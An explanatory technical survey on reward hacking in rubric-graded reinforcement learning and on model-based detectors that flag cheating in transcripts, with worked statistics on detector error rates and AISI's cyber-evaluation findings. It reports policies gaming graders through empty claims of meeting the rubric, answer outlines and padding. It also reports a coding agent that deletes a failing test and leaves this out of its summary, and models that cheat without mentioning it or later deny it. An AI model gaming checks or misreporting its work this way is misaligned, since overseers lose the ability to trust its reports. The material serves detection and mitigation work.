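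In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader. Every 20 steps, both graders scored its answers to 1,000 hard prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak.

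The team tracks four quantities. The *reference score* is its best estimate of quality, and the *gap* is the training grader's score minus the reference score. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training grader passes and the reference grader rejects. The *full-rubric reward* on the training prompts helps in judging a remedy, because if the gap narrows but this reward also drops, the remedy may only be slowing training.

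At step 600 of the medical run, the training grader passed 87.7% of the positive-weight criteria and the reference grader passed 48.7%. The training grader passed 41.5% of the criteria that the reference grader failed (overclaims), while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. Nearly all the disagreements therefore favoured the policy, whereas random grading errors would have gone both ways.

The remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, omitting the same ones for every rollout in a group. Leaving out half the criteria raised the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% without dropout to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, while the full-rubric reward barely changed. But the runs without dropout had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them at their peaks would have given a better policy, by the same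 measure, than training longer with dropout.

### Why a constant bias can't separate the curves

Recall that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which injects known biases into graders, models a score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If both graders mark the same answers, true quality cancels out of the difference. Ignoring noise, the gap at step $t$ is

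$$\text{gap}(t) = b_{\text{train}}(t) - b_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

where $b_{\text{train}}$ and $b_{\text{ref}}$ are the biases of the training and reference graders. Suppose true quality goes from 50 to 60 and then back to 55. A training grader that is always 10 points too generous gives 60, 70 and 65, and a reference grader that is always 5 points too harsh gives 45, 55 and 50. The gap is 15 points throughout, and both curves turn down together. For this reason, Yang and colleagues ignore the size of the gap and look only at whether the curves diverge.

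Real graders mark each criterion as met or unmet, so the gap between two graders' scores can widen even if their error rates stay the same. Suppose the training grader passes every criterion that an answer meets and 30% of those it doesn't, while the reference grader makes no mistakes. If the share of criteria met falls from 50% to 20%, the training grader's score falls from 65% to 44%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 24. Both scores still fall, so curves that move in opposite directions are better evidence of hacking than a gap that only widens.

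A change in either grader's bias can separate the curves. The training grader's bias grows if the policy learns which unsupported claims earn credit, which is reward hacking. The reference score can also fall while quality rises, for example if the reference grader underrates long answers and the policy starts to write longer ones for good reasons. If the policy learns to exploit something both graders overrate, such as a confident tone, both scores rise and the comparison doesn't reveal the hacking.

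Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule out a changing bias in the reference grader, so they also read the answers. Late in ordinary training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This makes hacking the much more likely explanation, although some of the fall in science scores may come from answers being cut off.

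### The exploitation rate

A gap between average scores doesn't separate the grader's long-standing mistakes from those the policy has just learned to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI look only at criteria that the policy has newly satisfied according to the training grader. They define

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)}J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}$$

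where the sums run over all criteria for all the evaluation prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all the graders in a reference panel reject it.

Suppose the training grader newly credits ten criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them. If all ten have equal weight, the exploitation rate is 40%. If the four rejected criteria are worth 10 points each and the other six are worth 5 each, the rate is 40/70, or 57%. A criterion that only two of three panel members reject doesn't count as exploited, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

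The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject they ran the same training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak training grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. They measured the exploitation rate every 25 steps on 300 test prompts. The agreement figures below come from the untrained model's answers.

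| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rates are much higher than the graders' ordinary error rates because they cover only criteria whose verdict has just changed, where mistakes are concentrated. The 39% at the first checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of hacking, and the rise to 65% is the more important result. The rate also rose by about 25 points for both the 14 and 32 billion parameter policies.

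A rising rate can also mean that real improvement is slowing. If the gains between checkpoints go from 600 real and 400 false to 215 real and 400 false, the rate rises from 40% to 65% even though the number of false credits is unchanged. A developer should therefore log the number of false credits as well as their share.

HealthBench scores support the view that the policy got worse. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training or on the panel, graded the answers. The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

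### How graders give undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits, which the team sorted into three kinds of error. One criterion from a medical rubric can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion** (36.0% of cases). The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions hemodilution, and the grader passes it anyway.
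- **Treating something implied as stated** (34.6%). The answer discusses anemia in pregnancy, and the grader assumes that it has made the point about plasma.
- **Imprecise matching** (29.4%). The answer mentions that blood volume rises in pregnancy, and the grader accepts this as the same claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the policies seem to have found more opportunities to trigger the same few grading mistakes. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some of the partial credit. Telling the grader to be strict is unlikely to be enough, because its instructions already required it to fail a criterion if any part was missing. The classification is less certain than the percentages make it look, because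 GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller version of it assigned the categories.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. As a cheaper signal, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how close the policy has come to writing, without the rubric, what it would write if it could see the rubric. For each prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. They then compute

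$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to answer $o$, first without the rubric and then with it. If those averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first to −1.0 and leaves the second alone, the gap closes to −0.1.

Within each of the four runs, the self-internalization gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off will nearly always correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak grader, both peaked in mid-training, while the training grader's score kept rising until at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak grader, across three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was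 smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13 points below its peak on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the training grader's peak gave a score between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it.

The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric in view got worse. The team checked this in both runs with the weak grader. In medicine, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Answer length doesn't explain the result either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

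The measure needs no second model, but it assumes that an answer written to satisfy the rubric is good. If the rubric is incomplete, the gap can keep shrinking while the answers get worse.

### When the rubric is at fault

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same three panel models the answers that the original and trained policies gave to 500 medical prompts. The trained policy came from the run with the strong training grader, where grader hacking was least severe. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

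The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy's answers became more complete because the rubrics mainly rewarded completeness. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims rose with their length. In an example that Yang and colleagues reproduce from the same collection of rubrics, the question asks only for the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. The rubric gives credit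 for including a section titled "Upper Age Limit", giving a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and using each of two technical terms at least twice.

The size of the reversal depends partly on how the team worded the second test. The team told the graders to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate concision, which directed them to faults that the rubrics ignored. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where a majority of the panel preferred the original model in about 57% of the decided comparisons and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The loss of factual correctness appeared on both sets of prompts and is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

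A better grader reduces the damage without removing its cause. Replacing the weak training grader with the strong one shrank the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a perfect grader would still give full marks to a bloated answer if no criterion penalised bloat. Grading with and without the rubric therefore helps to locate the fault:

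| Training grader's score | Reference score with the rubric | Reference score without the rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | The policy exploits the training grader's errors |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric omits something important |

### Criteria that compensate for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the same problem to the way rubrics add up points. If the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can miss the most important piece of advice and make up the lost points with several easy, minor ones. In the paper's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers from a Qwen3-4B model trained on medical rubrics, using two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* uses the detailed criteria written for each question. *Appropriateness* uses criteria that physicians agreed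 on and that the training didn't include, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same model graded the same answers on both measures, so the opposite changes must come from the criteria. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

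The paper then varied the reward, training three times with each version:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for a direct, relevant answer | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
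| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28 lost points, so the weighted sum is part of the cause. Adding a single criterion recovered 8.2 points, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubric was incomplete. The two explanations are compatible, and each repair recovered less than a third of the loss. Shortening the answers made almost no difference.

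A developer can detect this kind of incentive before training begins. The paper edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that dropped its main advice and added a technical term from the checklist would therefore score higher than the original.

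### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

The training grader can itself detect some reward hacking if it gets better instructions. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues trained the policy that ended its answers by claiming that they met the rubric. They regraded its answers with the training grader, Qwen3-32B, but told it to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. A further check removed credit if the quoted text did not appear in the answer, was only a heading, or called for content that the answer didn't supply.

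The keyword search had flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, and the team regraded only those. The average score for all 4,096 fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The new instructions alone brought it down to 0.422, so checking the quotations made little difference. This suggests the original grader could recognise empty claims but did not check for them under its original instructions.

A second policy began training with feedback on its own answers instead of imitating finished ones, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This comparison is of limited use because the search flagged just 1.7% of that policy's answers, so failing all of them would have lowered its score by only about 0.02. In a fairer test, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer in separate evaluation sets using similar instructions, and this kind of training still scored highest.

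Whoever writes stricter instructions also has to anticipate the exploit. In another run, the policy learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and the grader gave it 30 points out of 30. The team had to write a new rule to detect bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading them reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

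In the run with empty claims, all eight rollouts received full marks in 41.2% of groups at step 600, so the rubric reward gave no training signal for those groups.

### Choosing a reference grader

The reference grader should come from a different model family than both the policy and the training grader. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested graders on criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using several graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which measures graders' preference for their own model family, notes that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality, so a developer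 can't measure favouritism just by comparing two graders' averages.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Appropriateness fell 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only 8.2 when graded by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. Coverage rose 5.5 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.7 under Doubao-lite. The two graders also differ in other ways, so family may not explain the whole difference. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel has a related weakness. Both of their training graders and one of the three panel members came from OpenAI, and a single lenient panel member is enough to keep a false credit from counting toward the exploitation rate.

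Agreement with human experts is the usual evidence that a reference grader is reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker grader. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, within the panel's range, so when the panel rejects a fifth of the credits GPT-OSS-120B newly awarded, it isn't clear which is right.

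That test also used answers from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a grader. A grader may agree with experts on ordinary answers and still overrate answers that exploit its weaknesses, so the sample that experts grade should include answers from late in the training run. Experts don't fully agree with one another either. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a similar scale, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

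Adding more graders helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, it is 2.18. At the same correlation, a panel of three would provide 1.7 votes, and no number of graders could provide more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did as well as the panel. Marking a long answer against a rubric is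 a different task, so the exact figures may not carry over, but unanimous agreement is clearly weaker evidence than it appears. *JuryProbe* (2026) responds to the problem by identifying cases where graders are likely to miss the same false claim and sending them for checking against evidence.

Graders from different families can also disagree about what makes an answer good. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the length. Averaging the two verdicts would hide this disagreement, so the developer has to decide how much length is acceptable and write that into the grading instructions.

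Cost limits how often the reference grader can run. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it cost about 20 times as much as the training grader. A run of 600 steps with 512 rollouts per step requires 307,200 training grades. Regrading 300 answers every 20 steps requires only 9,000 reference grades, but at 20 times the price, they add 59% to the total grading cost. Regrading every 50 steps instead adds only 23%, but may locate the peak less precisely.

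If the budget allows, a developer can also train with the better grader. This may produce a better policy, as it did with GPT-OSS-120B, but the policy will then learn to exploit that grader's mistakes, and the developer will need a different reference. Information from the reference grader can also leak into training indirectly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to write its improved rubrics and to grade the resulting policies. As a check, it had another model write the rubrics, which changed appropriateness by less than two points.

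Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reference score causes a milder form of the same problem. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about one point, the highest score will overstate quality by about two points on average. The developer can still use the reference grader to decide when to stop training, but should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts, preferably with a grader that wasn't used to choose it.

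## Using a model to flag cheating in transcripts, and checking the flags

A reference grader judges the finished answer, which the policy may have reached by cheating, for example by copying it from a file it wasn't supposed to open. Hidden tests and planted exploits catch some of this, but only in tasks where someone has set them up. Developers therefore also have a language model read the *transcript*, the full record of a rollout, and estimate the probability that it contains reward hacking. They flag the transcripts that score above a threshold and check a sample by hand.

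### What the detector reads

The detector's input usually consists of the prompt, the policy's messages, its tool calls and their results. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt, instructing the model to reason about whether the transcript contains reward hacking and then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want it flagged.

A model that flags cheating needs to read more than the policy's final message. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to update a set of tests. In its reasoning, the agent mentions removing a failing test, and the file edits show the deletion. Its summary to the user leaves this out and lists the conversion of the tests as complete.

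*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) found that models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time.

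A developer can also show the detector several rollouts for the same prompt. Quan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved detection on coding transcripts. GRPO already samples rollouts in groups. A rollout that finishes a long task in two commands will stand out if the others took fifty. But if every rollout in the group uses the same exploit, the exploit may look like the normal way to do the task. Including a rollout from the starting model would give the detector something to compare the others with.

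### Deciding what counts as a hack

Definitions of cheating differ a lot. The prompt in *RH-Detect* covers tampering with tests, sycophancy (telling evaluators what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). AISI counts any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that the model takes to reach a goal by an unintended route. Failed attempts count, and the label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. For a training run, it makes sense to record attempts and successes separately, because a failed attempt earns no reward but still shows that the policy is looking for exploits.

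Flagging hacks also requires deciding whether thinking about one counts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts in which a model had labelled hacking sentence by sentence. The labels agreed with human ones reasonably well, with an F1 of 0.784. But in some of the labelled sentences, the policy was only considering a hack, which it sometimes went on to reject. The team had to run a second judge to check whether the policy committed to the hack in each sentence.

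A detector should also label degenerate answers separately, meaning those that are empty, cut off or stuck in a loop. Meek and colleagues tried to reduce hacking by *steering*, or changing a model's internal activations while it writes, and tested this on 309 prompts that state an exploitable grading rule. A judge decided whether each answer was a hack and, separately, whether it was degenerate.

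| Setting | Hack | Degenerate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42% | 4% | 54% |
| Steering at strength 24 | 12% | 6% | 82% |
| Steering at strength 28 | 6% | 11% | 83% |

Raising the strength from 24 to 28 halved the hacking rate, but degenerate answers rose almost as much as hacking fell, and the share of honest, complete answers barely changed. A developer who saw only the hacking rate would think the stronger setting was clearly better. The same mistake is possible during reinforcement learning, since a policy that collapses into repetition may also stop cheating.

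The team's coding tasks, which were impossible to solve honestly, had a similar gap, because a hacking rate of zero didn't mean that every rollout was honest work. With one steering setting, none of 60 rollouts contained a successful hack, but only 75% ended with an honest submission. The others included rollouts that never submitted anything.

### How well models detect hacks

*RH-Detect* puts eleven public datasets, with 92,761 entries, into a common format and sorts the behaviour into six categories. The main experiment uses 5,021 items from six of the datasets. Each item is a prompt and one response, and about half of the responses are hacks. The next table gives an example of each category and the accuracy of the four strongest detectors that Quan and colleagues ran on all six datasets.

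| Category | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Replacing the checking function with one that always passes | 98–100% |
| Output style gaming | Filling a recommendation letter with superlatives because positive words earn points | 91–95% |
| Deception | Reading the answer to a Wordle game from a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 90–92% |
| Evaluation gaming | Storing the expected outputs instead of writing the program | 79–92% |
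| Environment exploitation | Changing a test's time limit instead of fixing the code | 54–72% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user whatever the facts | Not in the main experiment |

The figure for environment exploitation is rough because it comes from at most 43 examples. The near-perfect figure for reward tampering may also overstate how well the detector works. Those items come from *Countdown-Code*, and Quan and colleagues label a transcript as a hack exactly when a particular check is missing from the rewritten test file, which is about the most visible kind of cheating. Under the same rule, the *Countdown-Code* model that cheated by changing the target number would count as honest.

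The team tested six commercially available models without training them for the task. Accuracy and the false-positive rate use a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per dataset | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
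| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The pooled AUROC compares every hack with every honest response, including those from other datasets. A detector can raise its score by ranking obvious hacks from one dataset above obviously honest answers from another, which doesn't help a developer with a single training environment. Averaging the AUROCs from each dataset avoids this problem, and Gemini scores higher than Qwen on that average.

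Running one of these small models over all 5,021 transcripts cost less than $5, or about a tenth of a cent each, so a developer could afford to check every rollout in many training runs.

### Weaker results on tool use

The four strongest detectors with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of agents using tools over many turns, than on the other four datasets. MALT, from the evaluation organization METR, contains agent runs on software and research tasks, and TRACE contains coding sessions with simulated tools.

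For Gemini, nearly all of the loss came from missed hacks. Its published scores imply that it caught about 94% of the hacks in the other datasets but only about 66% in MALT and TRACE, while its false-positive rate stayed at around 2%. If a detector raises few flags in a run with long agent rollouts, it may be missing hacks.

It isn't clear that tool use causes the problem. Quan and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in length, task and mix of hacks. MALT and TRACE are the only two of the six whose labels people checked, so part of the gap could come from differences in labelling. GPT-5 Nano was actually 9.4 points more accurate on these two than on the other four.

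There are two reasons to expect lower accuracy in a real training run than in this experiment. First, about 85% of the items come from datasets whose creators prompted a model to produce the hacks, and hacks written on request may be more blatant than those a policy discovers. Second, the experiment left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of MALT's 572 transcripts. The coding rollouts that Meek and colleagues used averaged roughly 80,000 tokens.

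HackBench, a benchmark that Meta released in October 2026, tests detectors on much longer transcripts. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, it contains 169 runs by research agents, with a median length of over a million characters. A typical run has hundreds of commands, one of which is a cheat, and the detector has to identify that command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of 64.9%, and all but one of the others scored below 53%. Finding the exact command is harder than flagging the transcript, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in *RH-Detect*. Most of the cheating was artificial, since Meta inserted it into 128 of the runs.

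### The effect of removing the reasoning

Quan and colleagues also varied what the detector could see, and the table gives the AUROC for each version. The first detector scored a different set of items from the other two, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Input | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Reasoning removed | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
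| Reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Suspicious excerpts chosen by the same model | – | 0.958 | 0.788 |

Removing the policy's reasoning helped the smallest detector, hurt the best one and made no difference to the third. Perhaps the extra text distracted the small model or the policy's justifications misled it, but the experiment doesn't test this. All three did badly when given only the reasoning, which fits AISI's finding that models often cheat without writing about it.

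Judging only excerpts from long transcripts would take less compute, but a detector can't recognize a hack if the excerpts leave it out, so accuracy depends on the model that selects them. When GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts for Qwen 3.5 Flash, the AUROC dropped from 0.958 to 0.879.

### Training a detector

A developer with labelled examples can also train a detector. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer yes or no, and its AUROC on new items from the same six datasets rose from 0.783 to 0.997. When they held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the average AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895. On School of Reward Hacks, the largest of the six, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

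The trained detector had evidently learned a lot about the datasets as well as about hacking. It was also more confident in some of its mistakes, so a score of 0.99 didn't mean a 99% chance of a hack. The developer should test a trained detector on an environment that wasn't used to train it before relying on it.

### Why most flags can be false

Half of the items in *RH-Detect* are hacks, but hacks may be rare early in a training run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which (1%) contain a hack. Assume the detector has Gemini's false-positive rate of 2.2% and catches 90% of hacks, close to the roughly 89% implied by Gemini's accuracy on this benchmark. It will flag 90 of the hacks and about 218 of the 9,900 honest transcripts, so only 29% of the 308 flags will be correct.

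The same detector looks very different at other rates of hacking:

| Share of transcripts with a hack | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 110 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 198 | 82% |
| 2% | 180 | 216 | 45% |
| 1% | 90 | 218 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 220 | 4% |

Rates near the bottom of the table are realistic. In 8,600 real coding sessions, Zhang found severe overselling of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. At a 1% hacking rate, using GPT-5 Nano as the detector would produce about 3,500 false flags and 85 true ones.

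Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more hacks. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 0.5%. The developer then gets 80 true flags and about 50 false ones, so 62% are correct. The higher threshold is a good choice if people have to read every flagged transcript. If a flag only sends the transcript to a stronger model, the lower threshold may be better.

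The right threshold depends on the detector. GPT-5 Nano tends to give everything high scores, so 0.5 is too low for it. Gemini and Qwen scored most honest responses near 0 and most hacks near 100, so adjusting the threshold helps less with them. For any detector, the developer should set the threshold using transcripts from the environment being monitored, because behaviour that is honest in one environment, such as editing a test file, may be cheating in another.

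### Estimating the true rate

The share of transcripts flagged is a poor estimate of how common hacking is. In the example it is 3.08%, three times the true rate. If the developer knows the detector's error rates, this can be corrected. Let $f$ be the share of transcripts flagged, $d$ the detection rate, $a$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the true share of hacks. Flags come from hacks and from honest transcripts, so

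$$f = \pi d + (1-\pi)a$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

In the example, this is (3.08 − 2.2)/(90 − 2.2), or 1.0%, as it should be.

When hacks are rare, the estimate depends heavily on $a$. The 2.2% comes from about 2,450 honest responses, so the true value could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 2.8% by chance alone. As $a$ rises across that range, the estimate for the same 308 flags falls from 1.7% to 0.3%. Errors in the detection rate matter much less. If the detector caught only 66% of hacks, as Gemini did on the tool-use datasets, the estimate would rise from 1.0% to 1.4%.

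If the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. Either the false-positive rate doesn't apply to these transcripts or hacking is too rare to measure this way.

Changes in the hacking rate are easier to estimate than the rate itself, because the false-positive rate mostly cancels out. If flags go from 3.1% to 4.9% between two checkpoints and the detector's error rates are constant, hacking has risen by about 2 percentage points (1.8 divided by 0.878, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). But the error rates may change as the policy's style changes during training. A policy that starts editing files more often for good reasons may cause more false positives.

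### Checking the flags by hand

Someone has to read transcripts to find out how often the detector is wrong. Checking the flagged transcripts is easier than checking the unflagged ones. If the developer reads a random 100 of the 308 flagged transcripts and finds 29 hacks, the estimated number of correct flags is about 89, plus or minus roughly 27.

The unflagged transcripts are harder to check because there are so many of them. In the example, 9,692 transcripts have no flag, and 10 of them contain a hack. A random sample of 300 would contain no hacks about 73% of the time. Finding none would only establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain hacks, which still allows for up to 97 missed hacks, more than the detector caught.

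A developer can find missed hacks more efficiently by reading extra transcripts where they are likely, such as those that score just below the threshold or pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Suppose 400 unflagged transcripts fail hidden tests, and the developer reads 200 of them and finds 4 hacks. Because the developer read half of the group, the estimate for the whole group is 8 hacks. The developer still needs a random sample of the unflagged transcripts outside these groups, since an unfamiliar hack may leave no such clue.

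Researchers can also estimate a monitor's detection rate by running it on hacks that people have already found. AISI did this with examples identified by hand to estimate how often its monitor missed cheating. The estimate will be too optimistic if the known examples are the obvious ones, which they often are.

Reviewers should judge the transcripts without knowing which ones the detector flagged, or they will tend to agree with it. They also need a written definition and a way to mark a case as unclear. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared a model judge with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, with little improvement from adding hidden tests. If 20 of 100 flagged transcripts are clear hacks and 15 are unclear, the share of flagged transcripts that are hacks should be reported as a range from 20% to 35%.

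The developer should repeat this check on recent transcripts as training goes on. This is especially important if the developer also uses the detector to penalize the model during training, since that makes the detector less reliable as a measure of cheating.

### AISI's cyber tests

AISI used a detector of this kind to measure cheating by leading models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Breaking in is the task, so a model cheats only if it goes outside the defined scope or does something the rules forbid. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that wasn't the target and probing the test software for the answer.

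All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter as well as capability.

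AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating, but this holds only if false flags are rare. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false flags, but even a well-tuned monitor will produce some. With the error rates from the worked example, a flag rate of 14.1% would correspond to a true rate of 13.6%, and a flag rate of 7.8% to a true rate of 6.4%. The correction is small here because cheating was fairly common.

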